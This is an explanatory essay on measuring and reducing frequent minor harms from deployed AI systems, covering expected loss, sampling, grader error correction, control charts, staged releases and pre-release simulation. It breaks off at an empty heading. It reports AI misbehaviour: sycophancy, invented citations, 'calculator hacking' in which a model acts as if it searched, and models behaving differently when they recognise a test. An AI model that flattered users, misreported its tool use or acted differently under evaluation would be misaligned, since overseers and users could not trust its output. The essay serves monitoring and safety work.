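# Methods for reducing frequent, minor harms from deployed AI systems

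## Why frequent minor harms and rare catastrophes need different methods

A deployed AI system is one that people other than its developers use, such as a chatbot, a search assistant or a customer service program. These systems make many mistakes, most of them small: a wrong answer about a refund, a refusal of a harmless request, flattery in place of criticism, a reference to a book that doesn't exist. Companies usually deal with such harms by counting errors, reading complaints, correcting the system and measuring again, having staff check the output, filtering it automatically and compensating customers. Most of these methods work only if errors occur regularly enough for companies to learn from them.

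AI systems may also fail very rarely and very badly, and developers then lack a steady supply of failures to learn from. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, developers often keep the habits of consumer software, where a failure is an inconvenience, even though AI increasingly controls infrastructure, financial markets and decisions that affect people's lives. Whether those habits are good enough depends on how often a harm occurs, how large it is and whether anyone can undo it.

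### Two kinds of harm and the middle between them

A *frequent minor harm* happens often enough to count, and each case is small and reversible. A *rare catastrophic failure* happens too rarely to count in advance, and a single case causes a very large or irreversible loss. *Severity* means the size of the loss in one case, including whether it can be undone.

Some cases of minor harm are well documented. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a traveller that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight, though the airline's rules didn't allow this. A tribunal in British Columbia later ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. In 2023 a judge fined lawyers in New York 5,000 dollars over a brief full of court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, within days because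 it flattered users too much. In each case somebody noticed the error and could correct most of it.

Collections of such cases are a poor guide to *prevalence*, the share of uses in which a harm occurs. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) classified 499 incidents from two public databases by the harm, the people affected and the failure that caused it. They warn that their collection probably misrepresents the range and frequency of real harms, because some events are more likely than others to reach a database, and because databases of single events leave out harms that build up over months. Such databases rarely include minor harms, such as a wrong answer that costs a customer four dollars.

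Many harms fall between minor and catastrophic. In one incident that Li and colleagues discuss, a chatbot convinced its user to have a dog put down. That harm is irreversible, but it is limited to one household. A leak of several thousand customer records is also an intermediate case, because it is too serious to settle with a voucher and an apology, but most companies would survive it.

Knowing how capable a model is helps little in placing a system on this scale. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research institute at Georgetown University, examined reports from the AI Incident Database and found that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with model capability. Many incidents involved single-purpose systems. The reports cover only harms that have already happened, so they are weaker evidence about unprecedented catastrophes.

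### Expected loss in an invented example

The usual way to put small and large harms on one scale is the *expected loss*, the average loss over a long period:

expected loss = number of uses × probability of harm per use × severity

The number of uses stands here for *exposure*, the number of occasions on which the harm could occur.

A hypothetical company's support assistant holds 1,000,000 conversations a day. It gives a wrong answer about the company's policy in 1 of every 200 conversations, and each wrong answer costs $4 on average. It fails severely once in a billion conversations, or once every 1,000 days on average, at a cost of $20 million. All these figures are assumptions, and no real operator could know the rate of severe failures so exactly.

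| | Wrong policy answer | Severe failure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per conversation | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Average frequency | 5,000 a day | 1 in 1,000 days |
| Severity | 4 dollars | 20 million dollars |
| Expected loss | 20,000 dollars a day | 20,000 dollars a day |
| Standard deviation of the daily loss | about 280 dollars | about 632,000 dollars |
| Chance of a day without a case | practically nil | 99.9% |

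The two failures have the same expected loss but differ in almost every other respect. One difference is the variance, which measures how widely results scatter around their average (the standard deviation in the table is its square root). If conversations fail independently, the variance of the daily loss is very nearly the expected loss multiplied by the severity. When expected losses are equal, variance is therefore roughly proportional to severity, and here the severe failure's variance is about five million times as large.

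Wrong answers and severe failures each have an expected loss of 7.3 million dollars a year. Losses from wrong answers will be within about 11,000 dollars of that figure in 95% of years. Losses from severe failures will never be close to it, because they are zero in 69% of years, 20 million dollars in 25%, and 40 million or more in the remaining 5% or so.

Assuming that errors are independent somewhat understates the risk from the minor harm. One model answers every customer, so a bad update can raise the error rate everywhere at once. If the rate rose from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20, the company would lose 200,000 dollars a day until it noticed, but the 50,000 wrong answers a day would make the problem easier to detect.

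Operators can also learn more quickly from experience with frequent harms than with rare ones. Suppose the company can recognise wrong answers and tries a repair that removes a fifth of them. The daily count falls from about 5,000 to about 4,000, while chance moves it by only about 70, so one day is enough to see the effect. For the severe failure, even a year may be too short to learn much. The chance of a year without a failure is 69% at the assumed rate and still 48% at twice that rate, so a manager who has just had such a year cannot tell which rate applies.

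In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a founding text of risk analysis, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) distinguish frequency, the measurable result of repeated trials, from probability, a degree of confidence when knowledge is incomplete. The company's 1 in 200 is a frequency, while its one in a billion is a probability and will remain one for years. Kaplan and Garrick would still use numbers where data are scarce, since probability is then all that is available. But the number depends on the argument behind it, and an operator can rely on a bad argument for a long time without any event showing that it is wrong.

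The last difference is that the company can pay for wrong answers out of each day's income, but a single severe failure can bankrupt it. Suppose the company sets aside the expected loss from severe failures, 20,000 dollars a day. The fund takes 1,000 days to reach the 20 million dollars that one failure costs, and there is a 63% chance that the first failure happens sooner. If the company has no other money, it will probably go bankrupt even though it calculated the fund correctly. A loss of 20 million dollars would not be a catastrophe for the world, but the same arithmetic applies to larger losses.

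### Rasmussen's three strategies

Industrial safety researchers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) drew on decades of work on hazardous plants to describe three safety strategies, each developed for a different kind of accident. He placed them on a graph of accident frequency against loss per accident, both on logarithmic scales, with a line that falls at 45 degrees. Every point on such a line has the same expected loss, because frequency times loss is constant. Both of the support assistant's harms would lie on one line. Rasmussen thought the line described what a mature society appears to accept, but accidents at different points on it still need different treatment.

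Frequent, small accidents, chiefly injuries at work, are at the top of the line, and the strategy for controlling them is *empirical*. The hazards are many and poorly defined, as on a building site, and they arise from so many separate work processes that nobody can analyse each one in advance. Such analysis is also unnecessary, because the number of injuries that cause lost working time measures the level of safety directly. Safety staff study past accidents statistically, remove common causes and watch whether the number falls. Wrong policy answers fit this description well, because they come from many different questions, each does little damage, and the operator has thousands of them to study.

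Rasmussen described an *evolutionary* strategy for larger, less frequent accidents such as hotel fires, aircraft crashes and train collisions. Engineers investigate the latest major accident and change the design in response. This works because the hazard is reasonably well defined, so investigators can reconstruct how a particular fire spread and block that path. Over the years the changes build up several lines of defence, and day-to-day risk management is largely a matter of checking that they still work. This approach would suit a leak of several thousand customer records. The operator may never have enough leaks to calculate a useful rate, but can learn from a single one which permission was too wide.

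For accidents such as the meltdown of a nuclear reactor, Rasmussen's strategy is *analytical*. The potential damage is so large, and the acceptable interval between accidents so long, that engineers cannot base the design on past accidents. They have to work from models that predict how an accident would unfold and how probable it is. The nuclear industry developed probabilistic risk analysis for this purpose. Analysts trace how combinations of faults would spread through the plant and estimate the probability of each dangerous combination from data on the individual faults. The design then relies on several independent defences, all of which would have to fail together before an accident could happen. Operators can test how often each defence fails by itself, but they must never wait to see all of them fail at once.

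The analytical strategy also changes how managers judge daily work. On a building site they can compare this year's injuries with last year's, but in a nuclear plant they have to compare what the staff do with the assumptions in the risk analysis, because a year without a meltdown is no evidence of good work. Rasmussen adds that such plants are tightly coupled, meaning that their parts act on one another in a fixed structure. This limits the paths an accident can take, so designers can prepare ways to stop an accident after it has begun.

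The three categories describe how strategies had developed in the past, and he wrote that the fast pace of change made it necessary to reconsider them. He argued that technology was changing faster than management, and management faster than law, and that information systems were tying organisations together, so that one decision could have rapid and distant effects. He added that most workplaces contain several hazards at once, so a company needs a set of strategies and some agreement about which one suits each hazard. *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Rasmussen and Svedung, 2000) goes further, concluding that risk management can no longer rely on responses to past accidents where hazards change frequently.

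This caveat matters a great deal for AI. If the invented company replaces its model every four months, it will go through about eight versions in 1,000 days, the average interval between severe failures. An investigation may then explain a failure in a version that the company is about to retire. This weakens the evolutionary strategy most. The empirical strategy suffers less because, although each new version makes the old error count obsolete, a new count takes only a day. The analytical strategy does not depend on accident data, but it requires engineers to understand how the system works. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for managing high-risk AI, notes that such understanding is especially important for events that are rare, hard to predict and very large in their effects. An analyst can trace a reactor's fixed layout pipe by pipe, but nobody has a comparable plan of a large language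 model. An AI system can therefore belong in Rasmussen's third category because of the damage it could do, yet lack the models of how it works that the category depends on.

### Correction after observation and prevention by prediction

The three strategies use two basic approaches. In *correction after observation*, people let the system run, see what goes wrong and change it. In *prevention by prediction*, they work out what could go wrong and block it beforehand. The evolutionary strategy combines the two, because people wait for one serious accident and then try to prevent the next.

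Correction works well where mistakes are visible and survivable. Rasmussen's *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management* gives the example of driving through Paris in the rush hour. Drivers do this very reliably because they can immediately see the effect of a slip and correct it.

*Low-stakes alignment* (2021), an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, states the conditions exactly. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about the average over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The system may then behave badly for a while in new circumstances, but retraining on them corrects it before anything irreversible happens.

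In his formal version, ρ is the largest difference that one decision can make, k is the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect, and T is the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that decides as its overseers would wish, within a fixed multiple of ρ × k × √T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks the longer the system runs. The goal is useful only if ρ × k, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

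In the support assistant example, ρ is 4 dollars for a wrong policy answer. If correction takes a day, k is a million conversations, and the product kρ is 4 million dollars, the damage if every answer that day were wrong. If correction takes a week, the worst case is 28 million dollars, more than the 20 million lost in a severe failure. Small stakes therefore justify relying on correction only when correction is quick. No correction is fast enough for the severe failure, because a single conversation can cause the whole loss.

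The mathematical guarantee holds for convex problems, which have a simple shape, but Christiano offers only a plausible argument for neural networks. He also assumes that the training has a good objective, meaning that somebody can tell a good decision from a bad one, and he accepts that harm could still accumulate in pieces too small for people to understand. He sets catastrophes aside as the other half of the problem, which he does not quite know how to formulate.

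In *Trial Without Error*, a letter he wrote after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1979) objected to the demand that nobody try anything new without a guarantee against error. He argued that there is no learning without error, and that early versions of any technology are unreliable until experience exposes their faults. Proving that no harm will occur is extremely expensive, because analysts must rule out one hypothetical danger after another. He also feared that the expense would drive out small firms and leave society with fewer ways to respond to the unexpected.

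His argument seems right for frequent minor harms. A company that tried to foresee every wrong refund answer before release would spend far more than 20,000 dollars a day on it and would still miss many. But the argument holds only if the errors are survivable, as Wildavsky acknowledged in the same letter: "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left". A year earlier, *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) had distinguished difficulties that people can overcome, and so may react to, from those they could not recover from and would have to anticipate.

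Anticipating a harm, however, requires knowing what it would be and how probable it is, and having a remedy that works without making things worse. Wildavsky and Wildavsky, in *Risk and Safety*, think these requirements are often impossible to meet. Predictions of rare catastrophes may therefore be poor, and the case for relying on them is partly that waiting to observe the first catastrophe would be too late.

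### Where the average misleads

If the company ranked its problems by expected loss, it would be indifferent between halving the number of wrong answers and halving the probability of a severe failure, because either would save an average of 10,000 dollars a day. But suppose it keeps a constant reserve of 10 million dollars and can't raise more. Halving the probability of a severe failure would lower the chance that one bankrupts the company within 1,000 days from 63% to 39%, while halving the number of wrong answers would leave that chance unchanged.

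Kaplan and Garrick reject the phrase "probability times consequence" because it equates a likely small loss with an unlikely large one, which they regard as clearly different. They define risk as a list of scenarios, each with its probability and its damage. The list can be drawn as a curve showing the probability of losing at least a given amount. The expected loss is only the mean of the curve. Wrong policy answers and the severe failure have the same mean but very different curves. For wrong policy answers, the chance that a day's loss exceeds a given sum is almost 100% up to $19,000 and almost zero beyond $21,000. For the severe failure, that chance is 0.1% for any sum up to $20 million.

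An insurer could make the average loss meaningful again by covering many such companies. Some would fail in years when others did not, so each could pay a premium close to its expected loss. This works if the failures are independent and if money can repair the damage. But companies that build on the same model may well fail together, and no amount of money can fully compensate the victims of some losses.

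Wildavsky objected in his letter to extra caution of this kind. He argued that a risk assessment already weighs the probability of each event by how awful it would be, so anyone who then adds "let's be conservative" counts the same fear twice. He has a point when the severity figure includes everything that people mind about the event. The 20 million dollars in the example covers only the bill. If the owners value the company's survival at a further 80 million, the severity becomes 100 million, the expected loss rises to 100,000 dollars a day, and the severe failure ranks first without any added caution. For a death or any other irreversible loss, somebody has to choose the figure, and the ranking depends on that choice.

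## Monitoring: measuring how often harm occurs and noticing when it changes

The support company's error rate of 1 in 200 was an assumption. A real operator has to keep measuring this rate, because it can change whenever the model, the company's policies or the customers' questions do. To monitor it, staff draw a sample of real conversations, and a *grader* (a person or model that follows a fixed instruction) labels each one as harmful or harmless. An analyst then estimates the prevalence of harm with a margin of error, compares it with earlier estimates and raises an alert if the change is larger than chance would explain. This routine works very well for wrong policy answers but produces almost no information about severe failures, however carefully the company follows it.

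### Sampling real conversations

The sample has to be random, so that every conversation has a known chance of selection. A standard formula then gives the number of conversations to grade:

sample size = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected prevalence, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. To measure a prevalence of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points, the company needs about 19,100 graded conversations, or 2% of a day's traffic. It would need almost the same number if it held 100 million conversations a day, but halving the margin of error would require four times as many.

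Rarer harms also require grading more conversations to reach the same relative precision. The margin of 0.1 points here is a fifth of the prevalence. For a harm that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, a margin of a fifth of the prevalence would require grading about 9.6 million conversations, which is all the traffic from almost ten days.

Operators can save effort by looking more often where they expect to find harm. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest has done this every day for over a year. Pinterest measures the share of a day's views that went to posts breaking a given rule, because some posts are seen far more than others. Its existing safety models give each post a risk score, and the sample favours posts with high scores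 and many views. Analysts then weight each sampled post by the inverse of its chance of selection, which removes the bias from sampling unevenly. A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because the score affects only which posts are graded.

Suppose the support company had a crude score that flagged a tenth of conversations as risky, and that these contained 80% of the wrong answers. It could take half its sample from the flagged conversations, weighting each of these by 0.2 and each of the others by 1.8. Grading about 9,900 conversations would then give the same precision as grading 19,100 drawn at random from all conversations.

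Some harms never appear in the text of a reply. AI agents carry out tasks through a series of tool calls, and many of their failures are visible only in the full record of those steps (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026). If the support assistant could issue refunds itself, a grader who read only its replies would miss a refund to the wrong account.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

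*Sensitivity* is the share of harmful cases that a grader marks as harmful, and *specificity* is the share of harmless cases that it marks as harmless. Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity checks 100,000 conversations, of which 500 contain a wrong policy answer. It marks 450 of the 500 as harmful, but it also marks 995 of the 99,500 harmless conversations as harmful (*false positives*). The measured prevalence is therefore about 1.4% (1,445 conversations) instead of the true 0.5%, and more than two-thirds of the conversations marked as harmful are harmless.

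Medical researchers had the same problem with screening tests, and Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the observed rate is the sum of the harmful cases that the grader catches and the harmless ones that it marks by mistake. Solving that equation for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

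For the support assistant this is (0.01445 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.5%.

The company doesn't know the grader's sensitivity and specificity in advance. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both from a calibration set of cases labelled by people, and widening the margin of error to account for the uncertainty in those estimates. The increase can be large. If people check 1,000 harmless conversations and find that the grader marked ten as harmful, its specificity is 99%, give or take 0.6 points. The corrected prevalence is then 0.5%, give or take 0.7 points, so the company couldn't rule out that its assistant makes no mistakes.

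People would have to label almost 48,000 harmless conversations to bring this part of the error down to 0.1 points, more than twice the 19,100 they would need to label to measure the prevalence once by hand. An automatic grader saves labeling work only because the company can reuse the same calibration every day.

For a harm this rare, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a true prevalence of 0.1%, a grader that wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless posts as harmful produces about as many false detections as real ones. Missing a tenth of the harmful posts lowers the estimate by only a tenth. Pinterest therefore writes its grading instructions to keep false positives down while still finding enough of the real cases. It applies the correction when the false positive rate exceeds roughly a tenth of the measured prevalence. The support company would always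 have to apply it under that rule.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction for grader errors becomes unstable when sensitivity plus specificity is close to 1, as it is for a grader that does little better than guessing. Even a fairly good grader may be useless for rare harms. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. The model's specificity was 96.8%, so the researchers had to treat any observed rate below 3.2% as zero. With a grader of that quality, the support company would observe a rate of about 3.6%, almost all of it false positives.

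Changes in the harm rate are easier to measure than its level. If the grader's error rates stay constant, its mistakes add the same amount to each day's figure, and a rise of 0.1 points in the true rate still raises the observed rate by 0.089 points. The company can detect an increase even if it is unsure of the grader's exact specificity. It can't rely on this when the grader changes, or when a new version of the assistant writes answers that the grader misreads more often, so each new version needs at least a small fresh calibration set.

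### Control charts and alerts

A change in the daily count of harms may be ordinary variation. Walter Shewhart, an engineer in the American telephone industry, devised the control chart in the 1920s to distinguish such variation from real faults in production. An analyst plots each day's rate on a chart with a centre line at the usual value and limits three standard deviations (three sigma) above and below it. Staff investigate when a point falls outside the limits and otherwise leave the process alone.

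Suppose the support company grades 10,000 conversations a day without error. The standard deviation is about 0.07 points, which puts the upper limit at 0.71%, and chance alone will cause a false alarm less than once a year. If the true rate rises from 0.5% to 0.6%, the measured rate has about a 7% chance of exceeding the limit each day, so the company will take about two weeks on average to notice. By then it will have given about 14,000 extra wrong answers, costing $56,000. If it grades a million conversations a day, the limit falls to 0.52%, and it will notice the rise on the first day. It would notice a jump to 5% on the first day with either sample size.

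With the 99% grader, the wait is much longer because false positives add noise to the daily figure. At 10,000 conversations a day, the rise from 0.5% to 0.6% would take about ten weeks to cross the limit. An operator can shorten the wait by charting weekly totals. With perfect grading, a week's 70,000 conversations would reveal the rise about three times in four. But a weekly chart is slower to show a sudden jump, so it makes sense to keep the daily chart too.

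Very large samples create the opposite problem of false alarms. At a million graded conversations a day, the limits are so narrow that an ordinary Monday, with more questions about weekend deliveries, may fall outside them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tracked misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that rates often changed more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Some of that change may come from adjustments OpenAI made during the deployments. Whatever the cause, operators have to set the limits from the variation they observe, because the textbook formula covers only random sampling error.

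Staff also need a procedure for responding to alerts. Dobi and colleagues describe a system at Pinterest that pages a staff member when the weekly change in prevalence exceeds the threshold for the relevant policy. Staff first have the grader label the same posts again, and send the posts that most affect the estimate to experts. They check the labels because grading errors tend to inflate the measured rate of a rare harm, and so may explain a sudden rise.

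### Staged release and error budgets

Most sudden changes follow an update, and the company can choose how many users receive it. In a *staged release*, the company gives the new version to a small, randomly chosen share of users and widens that share if the measured rate of harm doesn't rise. The rest keep the old version, so the company can compare the two versions over the same days and the same mix of questions, which a control chart doesn't allow.

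Suppose 1% of users get an update that raises the error rate to 5%. On the first day the assistant gives them 500 wrong answers instead of 50, and the company withdraws the update after 1,800 dollars of extra losses. Releasing it to everyone would have cost an extra 180,000 dollars that day. Returning all users to an earlier version is called a *rollback*. OpenAI used one to withdraw the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

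Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the company knows the old version's rate well, it needs about 41,000 graded conversations from the new version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 0.6% from 0.5%. This takes four days if 1% of users get the new version, or less than one day if 5% do. Testing on fewer users is more cautious, but it slows releases, including those that fix problems.

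Those four days would reveal almost nothing about the severe failure. Even if the update made severe failures a hundred times as likely, the chance of seeing one in 40,000 conversations would be 0.4%. The company would see good figures and move on to the next stage. A staged release does make a severe failure less likely while few people have the update, because there are fewer conversations in which one could occur, but it doesn't reduce the loss if one does.

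Operators also have to decide how much error to accept. Engineers who run large online services do this with an *error budget*, a practice Google popularized. They set a target below 100% and treat the difference as an allowance for errors. Developers may release new features until the allowance is used up, and then only repairs until the service is back within its target.

The support company might allow wrong answers in 0.6% of conversations over 30 days, or 180,000 wrong answers. Its usual error rate accounts for 150,000 of these, which leaves 30,000 for the effects of updates, at a cost of 120,000 dollars. An update that raised the error rate to 5% would use up those 30,000 in 16 hours. One that raised it to 0.6% would take the full 30 days, so the company could reasonably leave it in place while developers work on a repair. With the budget agreed in advance, developers and safety staff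 don't have to argue after every bad week about whether to withdraw an update.

The practice depends on errors being small and interchangeable. If the limit were one severe failure per billion conversations, the company's monthly allowance would be 0.03 failures. The allowance would go unused in almost every month, and a single failure would use up 33 months' worth. An unused allowance could also do harm, because managers may read it as permission to take more risks.

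### Forecasting harm before release

A staged release still tests the new version on customers. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how to estimate error rates before anyone uses the model. Researchers take real conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user message and have the new model write the next reply. They search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and use a grader model to count the known kinds. After the release, they run the same count on real traffic and compare it with the forecast.

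Williams and colleagues tested this *deployment simulation* on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4 they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content, encouragement of emotional dependence and false claims about tool use. They compared the forecasts with OpenAI's usual test, a set of hard prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

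The simulation was much better than the hard prompts at predicting whether a problem would grow or shrink. In the categories of forbidden content that the hard prompts cover, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation gave the right direction in 12 of them, and the hard prompts in seven. Over all 27 changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times. Only four of the 13 large changes concern GPT-5.4, though, and for the earlier models the researchers made their predictions after the outcomes were available.

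Overall, the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay where it had been with the previous model. The simulation came closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, so there was no sign of an advantage). Many rates had hardly moved, which made the previous figure hard to beat. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had the smaller error in eight. A company would therefore learn most from the simulation before an update that changes the rates a lot.

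The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been closer. To find the cause, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and found that most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the real one. They estimate that without those differences, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI reports that its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

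The published forecasts were also revised after the release of GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, and replaced it on 20 April, before they had looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two mistakes, one of which had made the hard prompts look worse than they were. They disclose all this, but the paper is still a developer's evaluation of its own method, with its own models as graders.

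Replayed conversations are also harder to tell from real use than artificial tests, which models often recognise and may behave differently in. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% or more for conventional tests. The method works to some extent without a developer's private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were roughly within a factor of three of the real rates on average, but were far worse for misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

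The support company could replay 41,000 of last week's conversations with a new version of the assistant before any customer used it. This would show how the new version answers the questions customers already ask, but not what they will ask once it can do something new or how they will react to its replies.

### Failures too rare to count

Simulation, like every other method based on counting, can't reliably detect harms below a certain frequency. OpenAI puts this limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages in these experiments. Williams and colleagues used a higher threshold of about 1 in 35,000 for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought of, because they assumed that their search would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. They add that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation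 of one million. The chance is about 10%, and for the support assistant's severe failure it would be 0.1%.

A company that has seen no failures can still estimate an upper limit on how common they are. If a failure has probability p, the chance of n conversations without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. After n conversations without a failure, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. Sheahan and Carroll apply the same arithmetic, noting that 100,000 samples give a 95% chance of catching at least one case of a behaviour that occurs 0.003% of the time.

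To show that severe failures occur less than once in a billion conversations, the company would need three billion conversations without one. At a million a day, that takes over eight years. If the company replaces the model every four months, each version will complete about 120 million conversations, and no failures in that many would show only that the rate is below 1 in 40 million, which is 25 times the target. An assistant that failed once in a billion conversations would have a 5% chance of completing three billion without a failure, so the company would be likely to pass this test only if its system were much safer than the standard.

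*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reached the same conclusion about flight software, which was required to fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Software that just met this requirement would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing. Butler and Finelli calculated that seeing one failure would take 1,141,550 years of testing with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once, and one failure would be too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

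They also considered whether engineers could repair each fault as it appeared and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the standard, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Correcting faults after observing them is limited because each repair leaves rarer faults, which take longer to find.

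They argue that combining several separately written programs doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the calculation then depends on the programs failing independently, and no feasible experiment can establish that at such low failure rates. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that scientific grounds support only relatively modest claims of reliability. Under both arguments, a system may still be extremely reliable without anyone being able to prove it by testing.

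An AI company has an advantage over aircraft engineers because it can run thousands of simulated conversations at once. Butler and Finelli accepted that testing becomes feasible when engineers can test a system much faster than it operates in real use. But three billion simulated conversations would prove little unless they included the unusual circumstances that lead to severe failures. Somebody would also have to recognise the failures, and Butler and Finelli observe that checking an output often takes longer than producing it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often rare harmful replies occur with fewer samples, but this only partly solves the problem of covering unusual circumstances.

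The company could run the grader on all traffic to catch the severe failure when it happens, instead of measuring its rate. With 99% specificity, the grader would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day, while a real severe failure would occur once in 1,000 days. Reviewing the alarms at two minutes each would take 42 full-time people and, at 30 dollars an hour, cost 10,000 dollars a day.

The expected loss from severe failures is 20,000 dollars a day, so this review would be well worth the money if reviewers caught them. But each reviewer would see 240 false alarms a day and a real failure only about once in 46,000 working days, and would have to recognise it immediately, before the damage was done. The 90% sensitivity is also a guess here, because the company has no collection of severe failures to test the grader on. To get down to one false alarm a day, the grader would need a specificity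 of 99.9999%. By the rule of three, people would have to check three million harmless conversations and find no false positives to confirm that figure.

### What operators monitor and what it costs

Operators may need to monitor more than error rates. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-4 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops with over 250 participants and on 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six categories. The examples for the support assistant in this table are invented.

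| Category | Question | Example for the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of wrong policy answers |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Outages and slow replies |
| Human factors | Is it transparent and of high quality for people? | Whether customers understand the answers |
| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Attempts to obtain other customers' records |
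| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Whether required notices appear |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups get worse service |

Counting works best for the first two rows. It works less well for the security row because an attacker who finds a weakness will use it repeatedly, so last month's low rate is a poor predictor of next month's.

The workshop participants reported that even routine monitoring is difficult. They lacked agreed standards, and one said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." They wanted better ways to set baselines and to decide how large a deviation should trigger action. Reliable labels, which every calibration set requires, often arrive late, are expensive or don't exist. Participants also disagreed about how often to measure, and asked whether "continuous" monitoring had to be continuous. The support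 company could decide how often to measure by calculating what delay would cost it. Each day of delay costs an extra 180,000 dollars after a rise to 5%, and 4,000 dollars after a rise to 0.6%.

Participants repeatedly raised the cost of computing and staff. They found it hard to hire qualified people, and warned that organisations without them may have blind spots and too much confidence in their figures. Rao and colleagues give no amounts for these costs, and the published figures are relative. Dobi and colleagues report that replacing human labelling with a language model made the work about 15 times faster at less than a tenth of the cost, with decisions of comparable quality.

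If a person takes two minutes to grade a conversation, at 30 dollars an hour, each graded conversation would cost the support company a dollar. A single measurement with 19,100 conversations would cost almost as much as a day's wrong answers, and grading 10,000 conversations a day by hand would cost half as much as the wrong answers do. If the company achieved Pinterest's saving, the daily cost would fall below 1,000 dollars, and monitoring would pay for itself once it helped remove a twentieth of the wrong answers. The company would also have to pay people to label the calibration set.

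Who pays for monitoring also affects its quality. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) warn in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives, and that independent monitors need money and access to data. Rao and colleagues note that firms gain little from publishing unfavourable results, which gives them some reason to limit that access.

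The other obstacle is privacy, because a person or a program must read what customers wrote to grade it. Grading a random sample of 10,000 conversations instead of all of them limits this exposure to 1% of a day's traffic. Removing names helps, but times and details of activity may still identify someone. Stein and colleagues suggest asking users to donate their data or analysing data in anonymous form.

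Both solutions affect the measurement. OpenAI's simulations used only conversations from people who allow their data to improve its models, and Williams and colleagues also left out business accounts, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. The resulting rates describe the remaining traffic and may not hold for the users whose conversations were excluded.

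## User reports: what complaints and ratings reveal and what they miss

User reports are good for finding problems that graders miss. A grader looks only for the harms its instructions describe, and only within the conversation. Users notice other harms too, and they know what happened afterwards, such as when a company refused a refund that its support assistant had promised. But many people who are harmed never report it, and those who do are not a random sample, so reports are a poor measure of how common a problem is.

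### Channels for reports

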